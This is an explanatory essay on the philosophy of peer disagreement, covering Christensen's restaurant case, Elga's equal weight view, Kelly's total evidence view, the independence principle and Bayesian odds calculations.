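# Peer disagreement: whether to revise a belief when equally able people, or machines, contradict it

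## What peer disagreement is

Peer disagreement is a dispute between people who have no good reason to think either of them is better placed to settle it. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, ask whether each person should move towards the other's opinion on discovering the disagreement, and if so, how far.

The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). You and four friends have dinner. You can all see the total on the bill, and you agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each share is $43. One of your friends does the same and becomes highly confident that it is $45. The two of you have divided many bills this way. You usually agree, and when you have disagreed, your friend has been right as often as you. Neither of you is especially tired tonight or has drunk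 much more wine or coffee than the other, and neither felt more or less sure of the sum than usual. How confident should you now be that you owe $43?

Christensen's conditions exclude the cases where it is easy to tell whether you should change your mind. If a friend thinks you probably had cereal this morning, and you vividly remember bacon and eggs, you have evidence that your friend lacks. If a parent cannot understand why the school orchestra has not made their child first violin, you can attribute that to parental bias. In cases like these you have little or no reason to change your mind, and if your friend were better informed or a better judge, you clearly should change it. In the restaurant case you have no such explanation for the disagreement. Your only reason to doubt your friend's arithmetic is that the result differs from yours, and it is far from obvious that you may count that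 as a reason.

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, finds the puzzle of peer disagreement in the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who thought that undecidable disputes drive us to suspend judgement, and in the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick held that if you have no more reason to suspect error in the other mind than in your own, comparing the two judgements must bring you to "a state of neutrality". Kelly also distinguishes the question of how people should respond when others contradict them from the psychological question of how they do respond, which Solomon Asch and later social psychologists studied.

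### Belief, confidence and matters of fact

On the simplest picture, you can believe a claim, disbelieve it, or suspend judgement. Two people disagree when their attitudes differ, so a believer disagrees with someone who suspends judgement as well as with someone who denies the claim. Because this picture is often too coarse, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), which Bryan Frances and Jonathan Matheson revised in February 2024, also covers differences in confidence. Philosophers measure confidence by a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Any difference in credence can then count as a disagreement, even between two people who would both say that they believe the claim. Frances and Matheson admit that this stretches the ordinary word a little, but it captures important cases in which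 neither person is sure. For example, Christensen imagines two meteorologists with equally good records who study the same data and arrive at credences of 0.55 and 0.45 in rain tomorrow.

The debate concerns questions that have a right answer, not matters of taste. If you like coriander and your sister hates it, neither of you has to be mistaken. Some philosophers infer from long-running disputes, especially in ethics, that the disputed questions have no right answer. Kelly sets that inference aside and works with cases where we are confident that there is one. An example is whether a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union played a part in Harry Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb, which historians may never agree on.

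Disputes about what to do need slightly different handling, because someone who suspends judgement must still choose what to do. Frances and Matheson describe a doctor, Laksha, who must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues lean different ways, and all of them think it a close call. She should probably suspend judgement about which treatment is best, but if she keeps investigating for days, she has in effect decided against surgery for those days. We can still include such cases in the debate by restating them as disputes about a claim, such as the claim that surgery is the best option, as long as we remember that somebody has to choose.

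The question of what it is rational to believe after a disagreement is also ambiguous. It can be about whether the response to the disagreement was rational or whether the resulting belief is, and the answers may differ. Jack, another of Frances and Matheson's characters, hears a bump in the night. Although he owns three cats, two dogs and an old house, he unreasonably concludes that there is an intruder. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. The inference is sensible given what he already believed, but the resulting belief is still bad. Similarly, a diner who got the arithmetic wrong might respond to a friend's answer exactly as they should and still hold a badly supported opinion afterwards.

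### Who counts as a peer

The term "epistemic peer" comes from Gary Gutting, who in 1982 applied it to people who are alike in intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Kelly's definition adds a condition about evidence. Two people are peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. "Equal" is approximate here, as when we call two people the same height, because no two people would be peers by an exact measure. Whether people are peers also depends on the subject, since someone who is objective about history may not be objective about their own work.

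Definitions of this kind list the factors behind good judgement. Another approach considers only how likely each person is to answer correctly. That likelihood depends on their ability, evidence and background knowledge, and also on the time they spent, their distractions and their biases. Two people can differ on several of these and still be equally likely to be right, for example because one thinks faster and the other took more care. Frances and Matheson use the term "likelihood peer" for someone you think is about as likely as you are to judge the claim correctly.

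That is not quite enough for the restaurant case, because you can regard someone as your likelihood peer and still not treat the two of you as equals in a disagreement. Suppose you believe that global warming is happening. You think that Taylor, who knows and respects the expert consensus about as much as you do, is about as likely as you to judge the matter correctly, which makes Taylor your likelihood peer. Before you hear Taylor's opinion, someone asks how likely it is that you would be right if Taylor turned out to deny global warming. You might well answer 95%. You are very confident of the claim, so you expect Taylor to accept it too, and if Taylor did not, you would suspect that Taylor had made a mistake.

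A little arithmetic shows how both judgements can stand. On a yes-or-no question, you and Taylor are right or wrong together whenever you agree, so any difference in your chances of being right must come from the cases where you disagree. Say you think there is a 2% chance that Taylor will disagree with you, and a 95% chance that you are right if so. Your overall chance of being right is then higher than Taylor's by 0.02 × (0.95 − 0.05), or 1.8 percentage points. Most people would call that "about equally likely". Within the disagreements, though, the odds are 19 to 1 in your favour. (If your overall chances were exactly equal, the odds in a disagreement would have to be exactly even. The whole example lives on the word "about".)

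Janice and Danny took the same mathematics classes all through school and often got different answers to their homework. When they did, each was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the other 20%. They both know these figures. After working out his answer to the next ordinary problem, Danny still thinks that if Janice has a different answer, hers is as likely to be right as his. Their records are equal on the problems where they disagreed, and that is the equality that matters. The same is true of you and your friend in the restaurant case. "Equally likely" need not mean 50% each, because Danny should give some credence to the possibility that both answers are wrong.

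Under Elga's (2006) definition in *Reflection and Disagreement*, you count a friend as a peer about a claim you are about to judge if and only if you think that, should the two of you disagree, each of you is equally likely to be mistaken. Elga concedes that this usage is nonstandard, but argues that it would be odd to call your friend a peer on a question if you expect her to be the one in error whenever you differ, however intelligent, honest and well informed you think she is.

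Elga's notion of an epistemic peer is the useful one for arguments over how to respond to disagreement. An epistemic peer, in his sense, is someone you count, before thinking the disputed question through, as equally likely to be right about it if the two of you disagree. The people you count as peers may not be your actual peers, since misleading evidence can lead you to reasonably take a wise adviser for a fool, but you have only your own estimate to go on. Frances and Matheson's version, the "conditional peer", applies after you have reached your own view but before you have heard the other person's. All of your reasoning about the disputed question happens between those two moments, and whether you may use that reasoning against a peer is one of the main things philosophers disagree about.

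Strictly speaking, peers are rare. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, calls peerhood a largely idealised notion, and in everyday life you often have no idea how you compare with the person contradicting you. You may know that you are cleverer than your neighbour but not which of you has followed local politics closely enough to predict next year's property taxes. Frances and Matheson compare this to judging weight. Hardly any two people weigh exactly the same, but if you cannot tell which of two people is heavier, you will make the same decisions as if their weights were equal. Croce likewise thinks it reasonable to treat someone whose standing you cannot judge as you would treat a peer. If that is right, the idealised cases apply to more real disagreements than they seem to. They do assume some competence, however, so they exclude people who are peers only because they are equally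 incompetent.

### Evidence about the question and evidence about the judge

Philosophers use the distinction between first-order and higher-order evidence to explain what kind of evidence a peer's contrary opinion is. First-order evidence bears directly on the disputed claim. Higher-order evidence is about how well you, or others, have judged the first-order evidence. Sophie Horowitz illustrates both with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022). Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised aeroplane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her gauges, dials and maps are first-order evidence, and she calculates from them that she has enough. Then she notices her altitude. At that height she risks hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs pilots' reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed, and she knows that pilots who do such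 calculations there get them right only half the time. This higher-order evidence gives her a reason to wonder whether she read the gauges and did the sums properly, though it has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank.

At the restaurant, the printed total and the agreed tip are first-order evidence, and your friend's answer of $45 is higher-order evidence that you may have miscalculated. For a third diner who has not attempted the sum, the same answer is ordinary testimony about what everyone owes. The distinction is therefore better understood as one between ways information can bear on a belief than as one between kinds of fact. Horowitz remarks that it is hard to find an uncontroversial definition of higher-order evidence, and Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, points out that writers have used the term for at least two things: evidence about whether your ways of responding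 to evidence are reliable, and evidence about which opinions your evidence supports.

### How far two opinions should move you

Bayesian epistemology, the study of rational degrees of belief, or credences, has a general rule for learning called conditionalisation. Your new credence in a claim should be your old credence in it conditional on what you have just learned. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, Hanti Lin breaks this into steps. You start with a list of possibilities and your credence in each. When you learn something, you reduce your credence in every possibility it rules out to zero, then scale up the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. If you thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another before, you still do.

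For disagreement it is easier to work with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. As James Joyce explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), conditionalising on some evidence amounts to one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

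The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Now take a yes-or-no claim about which you have no opinion, so that the odds are 1 to 1, and two judges who are each right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The first judge calls it true. A judge like this does so with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the odds become 4 to 1. If the second judge also calls it true, you multiply by 4 again and reach 16 to 1. If the second judge calls it false, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter, and you are back at 1 to 1. Lin's steps give the same result. These are your initial credences in the possibilities that survive once you have heard both judges:

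| | Both judges say "true" | First says "true", second says "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Claim is false | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Odds that it is true | 16 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| New credence | about 0.94 | 0.5 |

Agreement between two fairly good judges is much stronger evidence than either opinion alone, while their disagreement is no evidence either way. Agreement gives odds of 16 to 1 only if the judges are independent, meaning that, whether the claim is true or false, an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. If the second judge copied the first, their agreement would leave the odds at 4 to 1.

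The starting odds also matter. If you had started at 9 to 1 because of evidence neither judge had used, their opposite verdicts would have cancelled out and left you at 9 to 1. Conditionalisation does not determine what your starting odds should be, or what happens when you are one of the judges. If you may treat your own verdict as the output of another device that is right 80% of the time, a peer's contradiction returns you to the odds you held before you started thinking. The main dispute is over whether you must treat your own verdict this way.

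### The main positions

Conciliationists hold that a peer's disagreement normally requires you to move towards the peer's opinion. Elga defends the strongest common form of conciliationism, the equal weight view, on which a peer's verdict counts exactly as much as your own. He rejects the extra weight view, on which you should move towards your peer but less than halfway. On the steadfast view, which Kelly defended in 2006, you can sometimes rationally keep your opinion unchanged after learning that a peer disagrees. Some defend standing firm with the right-reasons view, on which what you should do depends on who has in fact assessed the evidence correctly. On Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view, how far you should move depends on how strong your justification was before you heard of the disagreement. Kelly later preferred the total evidence view, on which you should believe whatever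 the original evidence and the peers' opinions together support.

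## The case for giving a peer's opinion equal weight

### Clear cases

Much of the appeal of the equal weight view comes from simple examples. Richard Feldman imagines that you and he are looking out of a window at a college quad. You have equally good eyesight, and you each know the other is honest. Feldman seems to see a person in a blue coat in the middle of the quad, and you seem to see nobody. It would be strange for either of you to stay as confident as before. In *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, Bogardus (2009) discusses this case alongside the restaurant bill case and argues that the more formal arguments for the view would lose most or all of their force without the intuitions that such cases prompt.

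Even opponents of the view accept some of these verdicts. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly describes two equally attentive people standing side by side at the finish of a very close horse race. One thinks Horse A looked like the winner, and the other thinks Horse B did. Kelly agrees that both should suspend judgement, but he thinks his own total evidence view gives the same result. The two start with different evidence because the finish looked different to each of them. Once they have talked, they share both pieces of evidence, which together favour neither horse.

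He treats some disagreements about arithmetic the same way. You and a friend add ten three-digit numbers in your heads as someone reads them out, and neither of you tries to remember a number after adding it. In past games, you have each made about the same number of mistakes. You get 5,863 and your friend gets 5,883. Neither of you can recheck the numbers, so the two totals are the only evidence you have left, and they support both answers equally.

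These cases therefore count heavily against favouring an opinion just because it is yours. They count much less against Kelly's view that it matters how well each person judged the evidence. To decide between his view and the equal weight view, we need cases in which both people still have the same evidence in front of them but one has judged it better. Philosophers disagree about those cases.

### Two thermometers

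Suppose your thermometer reads 68 degrees and your friend's reads 72, and the two have been equally reliable in the past. You would be foolish to keep believing it is 68 degrees just because that thermometer is yours. Defenders of equal weight argue that, likewise, if you and your friend have been equally reliable judges, the fact that a judgement is yours is no reason to prefer it. *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar general approach, on which we should match our confidence in a claim to our expected reliability, as we would with a measuring instrument.

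Kelly replies that we see only a thermometer's reading, whereas peers who have compared notes know each other's reasons, so you may be able to see that your friend has reasoned badly. But this helps only if you can tell good reasoning from bad, and your friend thinks the bad reasoning is yours. Kelly's answer is that someone who recognises what the evidence supports typically has a better justification for thinking they have judged it correctly than someone who has misjudged it, even if both feel equally sure. He is right that the thermometer comparison assumes the opposite without arguing for it. It's less clear how his answer would help two people who each believe they have judged the evidence correctly.

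White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether you should think of your own faculties as a third party would, as one more instrument. If you should, it seems that you cannot reasonably trust your convictions over a peer's without some prior reason to think you are more likely to be right. White does, however, offer probabilistic grounds for thinking that this predicament may be less bad than it seems. Enoch (2010), in *Not Just a Truthometer*, argues that we cannot and should not treat ourselves merely as devices with a certain probability of tracking the truth, a picture he thinks is the main motivation for the equal weight view.

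### Testimony does not expire when you form an opinion

If you have no opinion about whether it will rain, a reliable forecaster's prediction is evidence that it will. Kelly compares the prediction to litmus paper turning red, which is evidence of acid because it reliably indicates acid. Suppose you had studied the charts and reached your own conclusion before you heard the forecast. The forecaster is no less reliable because you reached a conclusion first, so the forecast should still count as evidence.

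By the odds arithmetic from the previous section, you reach the same credence whether you hear your friend's opinion before or after studying the evidence. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, so hearing her deny it divides your odds by 4. Suppose also that your own study of the evidence multiplies your odds by 9, and that her errors are independent of yours. Starting from 1 to 1, your odds go to 1 to 4 and then 9 to 4 if you hear her first, or to 9 to 1 and then 9 to 4 if you study the evidence first. Either way, your final credence is about 0.69.

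This argument supports giving your friend's opinion some weight, but it doesn't show that the weight should be equal. Because she is right 80% of the time, you divide the odds of the claim by 4 when she denies it, but the argument doesn't settle what to multiply them by for your own judgment. If you multiply by 9 because you think the evidence favours the claim that strongly, you still believe it afterwards. If you multiply by 4 because you are also right 80% of the time, you end up at even odds. To justify using 4, you need the thermometer comparison or something like it.

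The argument does rule out ignoring a peer altogether. In another of Kelly's examples, a mathematician working alone finds a genuine proof of a famous conjecture and is rightly almost certain of it. Four colleagues independently examine the proof and each declares it unsound, and eventually the whole mathematical community agrees with them. The mathematician can't reasonably remain almost certain, so each colleague's opinion must have deserved some weight. If it had been reasonable to ignore the first colleague, it would have been reasonable to ignore the second for the same reason, and so on.

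### The horse-race argument

Elga argues that a peer's opinion deserves equal weight, not just some weight, because favouring your own leads to an absurd result. Suppose you and a friend are about to judge a race between Horse A and Horse B. You regard her as a peer, so you think that if you disagree, each of you is equally likely to be mistaken. You then become confident that A won, and she becomes equally confident that B did. If you could now reasonably be 70% confident that you are right, you would have some evidence that you judged this race correctly and she didn't, and so some evidence that you are the better judge. But you have learned only that the two of you disagree, and Elga finds it absurd that this could be evidence of your superiority.

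The absurdity is easier to see over a long series. Suppose you disagree about 100 races, and nobody tells either of you the results. If you are 70% confident of being right each time, you should expect to have been right about 70 races, with your friend right about the other 30. We can also calculate how confident you should be that your record is better than hers:

| Your confidence in each disagreement | Races you expect to have judged correctly | Probability that your record is better |
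|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 46%, with an 8% chance of a tie |
| 60% | 60 | 97% |
| 70% | 70 | 99.998% |

If you give your own opinion a 70% chance of being right in each disagreement, the chance that you don't have the better record is about 1 in 45,000. You would therefore be extremely confident that you were the better judge, without having checked a photograph of any finish. Your friend could use the same reasoning to conclude the opposite. Even a modest preference for your own opinion, at 60%, would leave you with very little doubt.

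These figures assume that being right about one race is no evidence of being right about the others. If you thought instead that one of you had been right about all 100 races, you would stay at 70%. That is a smaller change, but you would still have gone from regarding your friend as an equal to thinking yourself probably the better judge, simply because you disagreed.

Elga adds that it makes no difference if you were in fact the better judge, because comparing your verdicts with your peer's wouldn't reveal it. A similar argument shows that you should not give your verdict less weight than your peer's. You should therefore be 50% confident that you are right, and Elga thinks the same reasoning applies when two people judge a claim on shared evidence.

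### The refined formula

A confidence of 50% is right only if nothing about the occasion favours either of you. Suppose the day turns extremely hot, and you know that your friend, unlike you, can't think straight in the heat. Beforehand, you would have put the chance that she would be the mistaken one in a hot-weather disagreement at 80%. When such a disagreement arises, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken. Elga generalises this into a rule:

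your credence that you are right = your prior credence that you would be right, given a disagreement in these circumstances

Your prior opinion of a friend, in Elga's sense, is the one you have when you set aside your reasoning about the disputed issue, along with whatever you know of hers. It need not be an opinion you held earlier, since you may have thought the issue through years before you met her. Elga compares this to asking what you think of Jennifer Lopez, whom you know both from meeting her and from the tabloids, leaving aside what the tabloids say. The question makes sense even if there was never a time when you had met her but not read about her. Philosophers also dispute whether you must set your own reasoning aside, a requirement known as the independence principle.

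The circumstances can include how much coffee each of you drank, how much scratch paper you had, how confident each of you felt, and, if your friend often forgets to carry 1s, whether the sum involved carrying many of them. They must not include the steps of your calculation, because you would then have to redo the sum to work out your "prior" credence, and the rule would amount to conditionalising on everything you have learned. As Bogardus explains it, you conditionalise on only part of your evidence.

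Despite the view's name, you give someone's opinion the same weight as your own only if you expect them to be right as often as you when you disagree. Suppose you expect an accountant to be right in three out of four of your disagreements about tax, and yourself to be right in the fourth. If you disagree about tax, you should then be 25% confident that you are right. With a beginner, the figures might be reversed. Even with someone you expect to do as well as you, your confidence may be below 50%. Danny, for example, should be 40% confident of his own answer when Janice has a different one.

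The rule also differs from averaging credences. Elga points out that you might count someone as a peer about arithmetic but less than a peer about euthanasia, so you can't average all your credences with hers. Averaging can also give the wrong result on a single question. In a more general version of the rule, your credence in the disputed claim should equal your prior credence in it, conditional on how the two of you evaluated it. This version also covers agreement. When the two independent judges from the previous section both call a claim true, each with a credence of 0.8, the average is still 0.8, but the chance that they are right is about 0.94. Elga also accepts that if a friend has been wrong often enough about closely related questions, her disagreement should make you more confident, which averaging can't do because an average always lies between the two credences.

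### Do the replies succeed?

Kelly agrees that the horse-race argument refutes the extra weight view, but denies that it applies to his own. It assumes that you should be 70% confident whenever you disagree, and he accepts no fixed figure. On the total evidence view, the evidence will sometimes favour your answer and sometimes your friend's, and your confidence should vary accordingly. Elga argues that comparing verdicts can't reveal the better judge, but Kelly replies that you also have the evidence behind them. If you disagree with a friend many times, and usually hold your view because you have appreciated the evidence more accurately, he sees nothing absurd in gradually concluding that you are the better judge.

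This reply blocks the argument against the total evidence view. For the races themselves, Kelly already agrees that you should suspend judgement, so 100 conflicting glimpses give you no reason to think yourself superior. For claims judged on shared evidence, Elga must also assume that you may not use your own reading of that evidence to decide who erred, which Kelly denies. A weakness of the reply is that someone who judges the evidence badly could go through the same 100 disagreements and finish just as sure of being the better judge. Kelly can say that this person is unreasonable, but the person may have no way of noticing.

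Kelly also argues that a general ban on this kind of reasoning would make it too hard to discover that you have overrated someone. Suppose another member of a seminar seems sensible at the first meeting, so you come to regard them as a peer. Over the term you often disagree, and their arguments and answers to objections seem weak to you. By the end you no longer consider them a peer. This could be reasonable, although it could also result from your own dogmatism. The example is persuasive because we often do find out about people this way. A defender of Elga can explain part of it, because you can sometimes tell that a person has dodged an objection without assuming that their conclusion is false. It is harder to explain cases where your only complaint is that they keep misjudging the evidence.

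The order in which you learn things causes another difficulty. Suppose you first learn that you and a friend disagree on many moral questions, conclude that she is not your peer, and only later learn how much you agree on. Now suppose instead that you learn of the agreements first and accept her as a peer before you learn of the disagreements. You end up knowing the same things in both cases. Yet Kelly argues that if you may never demote a peer because of disagreements, you must suspend judgement only in the second case. Elga has a partial answer. Since "prior" does not refer to a time, you can apply his rule to everything you know at the end, so the order no longer matters. That still leaves open whether your views on the other disputed questions may count against your friend. Elga lets them count when he discusses political opponents, which is hard to reconcile with a strict ban on demoting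 peers because of disagreements.

Another reply is that the problem also affects theories other than the rivals of equal weight. The problem, which philosophers call "bootstrapping", is that a theory lets you use a source's own outputs to show that the source is reliable. In a talk at UC Santa Cruz, Roger White described looking at coloured cards, judging each to be the colour it appeared, and concluding from the perfect match that his colour vision must be highly reliable. Most of us find that reasoning absurd, but White observed that many well-motivated theories of knowledge seem to permit it. Kelly accuses the equal weight view of bootstrapping too, since two people who have misjudged the evidence in the same way could make their belief reasonable just by learning that they agree. If the problem is this widespread, it is weaker evidence against any one theory, but that does not make it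 reasonable to conclude from 100 unresolved disputes that you are the better judge.

Enoch is more willing to accept the conclusion that Elga calls absurd. Lee writes in *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide* that Enoch's argument starts from the fact that you can only assess other people's reliability from your own point of view. Much of your evidence about a friend is her track record as you see it, so each time she seems wrong to you, you have some reason to trust her less. In Lee's example, Lee thinks a chocolate mousse contains a chocolate called Guanaja, and Solomon, an equally knowledgeable friend, thinks it doesn't. The mere fact that they disagree would count equally against them both. On Enoch's account, Lee's reason for trusting Solomon less is that Solomon denies that the mousse contains Guanaja when in fact it does. Enoch accepts that this begs the question against Solomon,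 but thinks we have to reason this way to avoid radical scepticism.

Fabienne Peter objects that you could demote your friend on these grounds only if you could rule out that the mistake was yours. David Christensen points out that if a peer's apparent error is evidence against the peer, the peer's disagreement is also evidence against you. Applied to the mousse, Gurpreet Rattan's version of this objection would be that Solomon can reason about Lee in exactly the same way, and that Lee can see this.

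 Lee finds these objections decisive, because nearly everyone knows that they are fallible and that their opponent thinks them wrong.

How confident you should be that A won depends largely on what you take yourself to have learned at the racetrack. If you update on "A won, and my friend said B", you become certain that she was wrong. If you update on "it looked to me as though A won, and my friend said B", you stay at 50%, because you regarded her as a peer. When a peer contradicts you, which horse won is the point in doubt, even though Enoch is right that we normally reason from how things are and not from how they look to us. Anyone who wants to settle between 50% and certainty, at 70% for example, has to explain how far you may still rely on "A won", and Enoch himself thinks that there is very little positive theory to give about peer disagreement in general.

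## What may count as a reason to discount a peer

Suppose you think Horse A won and your friend thinks Horse B won. Conciliationists usually say that you may not use your own belief as evidence that she is mistaken, and they appeal to the independence principle. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011) gives the version that later writers usually discuss. On this version, when you decide whether or how to revise your belief about a claim P in response to another person's stated belief about P, you must evaluate the epistemic credentials of their belief without relying on the reasoning behind your initial one. Those credentials are whatever affects how likely the person is to be right, such as their intelligence, their knowledge of the evidence and whether they are drunk.

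The principle is meant to stop you from arguing in a circle: "I concluded P, my peer denies it, so my peer is wrong, and I can ignore the disagreement." If this were a good argument, an amateur could use it to dismiss every expert in a field. Forbidding you to assume P itself would not be enough. Suppose you calculated that each share of the restaurant bill was $42.87, then rounded it up to $43. You could object that your friend's $45 can't be right because the unrounded share is $42.87. You haven't used $43 as a premise, but you have still assumed that your arithmetic was correct, which is the point in doubt.

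Facts about how each of you reasoned can still count as reasons to discount your friend's opinion. Examples from Frances and Matheson in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are that she had too much to drink, that she is unusually tired, or that you double-checked and she didn't. The claim that the shares really are $43 doesn't count, and neither does the bare fact that she disagrees with you. A useful test is whether you could have accepted the reason before you saw the bill. Sometimes even the content of an opinion passes this test. Christensen thinks you can discount a friend's confident belief that she is the messiah, because such beliefs are a known sign of mental derangement. You can know that without investigating whether she is the messiah.

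Christensen uses a $71.20 bill for two people to argue that you should set your reasoning aside to some extent, instead of just weighing it against your friend's answer. With a 20% tip the total is $85.44, so each share is $42.72, or $43 rounded up. This reasoning is conclusive, so if you give it full weight you have no room for doubt. Nothing about your friend, or about how often people slip in mental arithmetic, changes what half of $85.44 is. Anyone who thinks you should be even slightly unsure of a sum you did in your head must therefore think you should set the sum partly aside. This is a good argument against conceding a little to a peer without setting anything aside. But it only supports setting your reasoning partly aside, and the independence principle requires you to set it aside completely when you assess the other person.

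### Absurd answers

The independence principle seems to go wrong when the other person's answer is absurd. Elga considers a modest dinner at which you calculate that you owe $28 and your friend calculates $280. Jennifer Lackey imagines working out with her colleague Harry how many people from their department will attend a conference. She says that two are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, which makes four, and Harry objects that 2+2 does not equal 4. Hardly anyone thinks that you should split the difference with your friend, or that Lackey should begin to doubt that 2+2=4. But the obvious reason for thinking Harry is wrong is that 2+2=4, and under the principle Lackey may not use that reason.

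Lackey concludes that we should reject the principle. In *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, Lackey (2008) argues that how much you should revise a belief after a disagreement depends mainly on how confident you were justified in being beforehand and on what she calls personal information, which is what you know about your own condition and don't know, or don't know as well, about the other person's. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, quotes some of her examples, in which you may know that you are not depressed, exhausted or suffering side effects from medication, without knowing the same about your opponent. If you were already highly justified in your belief, this extra knowledge makes it reasonable to think that something is wrong with the other person, and so to stop regarding them as a peer. In the ordinary restaurant case you were not so highly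 justified, and Lackey agrees that you should revise your belief substantially.

### Explaining the absurd cases without breaking the rule

Christensen accepts most of this but denies that you have to break the independence principle. Suppose you and your friend each work out the bill on paper, check it several times and confirm it on a reliable calculator. You keep getting $43, and she tells you she kept getting $45. Two alert, sincere people who took this much care would almost never get different answers, so one of you is probably confused, only pretending to check, or joking. You can rule out most of these explanations for yourself but not for her.

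The care you both took matters, as some invented figures show. Suppose that each of you has a 2% chance of making an ordinary slip in a mental sum. You also think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that your friend is joking or badly confused, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that you are. If you disagree, and exactly one of you is right, there is a 50.1% chance that the mistake is hers. Now suppose that you both check so carefully that the chance of an undetected slip falls to one in a million each. If you still disagree, the chance that the mistake is hers rises to about 90%. Your personal information is the same in both cases, but it makes a large difference only when careful checking has made ordinary slips much rarer than joking or confusion.

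You can do this calculation without knowing whether the answer is $43 or $45, and could have done it before the bill arrived. It relies on your method being reliable, but doesn't assume that the result was correct. The same explanation works for Harry, who is much more likely to be joking than to be sincerely mistaken about 2+2.

Elga's refined formula gives a similar result. Under it, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been beforehand, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Those circumstances include your reaction that your friend's answer of $280 is utterly insane. Before doing the sum, you would probably have said that if you found her answer insane, you were much more likely to be right than she was.

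But if she finds your $28 just as insane, Elga's answer depends on what you would have expected in such a standoff. Suppose you have had many of them, and each of you has had to concede about half the time. On Elga's view, you should then think her as likely to be right as you are, which he finds plausible. Bogardus finds it deeply implausible, because he thinks you can see that her answer is false. Elga's verdict is easier to accept given your history, since someone who has confidently called the right answer insane in half of these standoffs should not put much trust in the feeling that an answer is insane.

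Bogardus also criticises Christensen's earlier explanation of a version of the case where your friend's answer is $450, more than the whole bill. Christensen suggested that you had checked your answer against common sense and your friend probably hadn't. Bogardus objects that you know you made this check only by remembering or introspecting your reasoning, so you haven't set that reasoning aside. This objection isn't strong, because you can remember making a check without assuming that you made it correctly. His more serious objection is that you still wouldn't take $450 seriously if you learned that your friend had made the same check.

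Bogardus thinks that in such cases you "just see" that the answer is wrong, as you just see that 2+2=4. You don't rely on a report from your faculties, as you would with a long sum. If your friend can't see that the answer is wrong, she lacks evidence that you have, and if she sees it and still denies it, her mind is malfunctioning. Christensen describes a case that counts against this proposal. Two people with extraordinary powers of calculation can each "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime, and they are equally and almost perfectly accurate. One "sees" that a number is prime, and the other "sees" that it isn't. Both should become less confident, even though the answer seems plain to each. Bogardus can reply that at least one of them doesn't really see the answer, but neither can tell which.

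### A winning lottery ticket

Being very confident, even with good reason, does not by itself justify dismissing a contrary opinion. Christensen shows this with a lottery in which each of a million tickets carries three six-digit numbers, and their sum is the seven-digit number entered in the draw. Your friend has one ticket, so you are rightly 99.9999% confident that it lost. You add up the numbers in your head, compare the total with the winning number in the newspaper and find that they don't match. She does the same and announces, "I won!" If you can rule out a joke, you should become far less confident that she lost.

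To see why, suppose that each of you gets such a sum wrong 1% of the time, that your errors are independent, and that a wrong total has a one-in-a-million chance of being the winning number. We can then multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio at each step:

| What you have learned | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the ticket won |
|---|---|---|
| Only that there are a million tickets | | about 1 to 1 million |
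| Your total doesn't match | 0.01 ÷ 1 | about 1 to 100 million |
| Her total matches | 0.99 ÷ 0.00000001 | about 1 to 1 |

If the ticket won, you must have made a mistake, and the chance of that was 1%. If it lost, your friend must have made a mistake that happened to give her the winning number, and the chance of that was 1% of one in a million. A mistake of exactly that sort is as rare as a winning ticket, so the two cancel out. You have no reason to think that she was the one who added wrongly, so your credence that she won should be just under 50%.

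The assumption that your friend isn't joking matters. If she would jokingly claim to have won on one in every 10,000 losing tickets, a joke is 10,000 times likelier than a mistaken match, and you should give her only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of having won. With a real friend, then, Lackey could say that your personal information about your own sincerity justifies a good deal of suspicion. Lackey's position is harder to defend once you have ruled out a joke. You were extremely confident, with good reason, and you still know slightly more about your own alertness than about your friend's, but that small advantage doesn't entitle you to dismiss her.

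Besong objects to Lackey's view for a similar reason. He reads her as holding that disagreement never rationally requires you to lose any confidence in a highly justified belief if you know more about your own mental condition than about your opponent's. You almost always do, so hardly any disagreement could count against such a belief. In Besong's example, Keith sees a man steal a library book and recognises him as a student, Tom Grabit. The man runs away when Keith calls out Tom's name. Keith's colleague Terence then tells him that Tom had planned to be at a conference thousands of miles away and has an identical twin. Keith would be dogmatic if he remained just as sure that the thief was Tom.

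Keith should lose some confidence, but the twin would be a reason to do so even if Terence had no opinion about who took the book. The example is therefore a less direct test of disagreement than the lottery. Besong also considers Michael Bergmann's weaker view, that you may stand firm only if thinking your opponent mistaken is the most rational response in the circumstances. This view avoids the dogmatism, but Besong complains that it doesn't specify when that response is the most rational.

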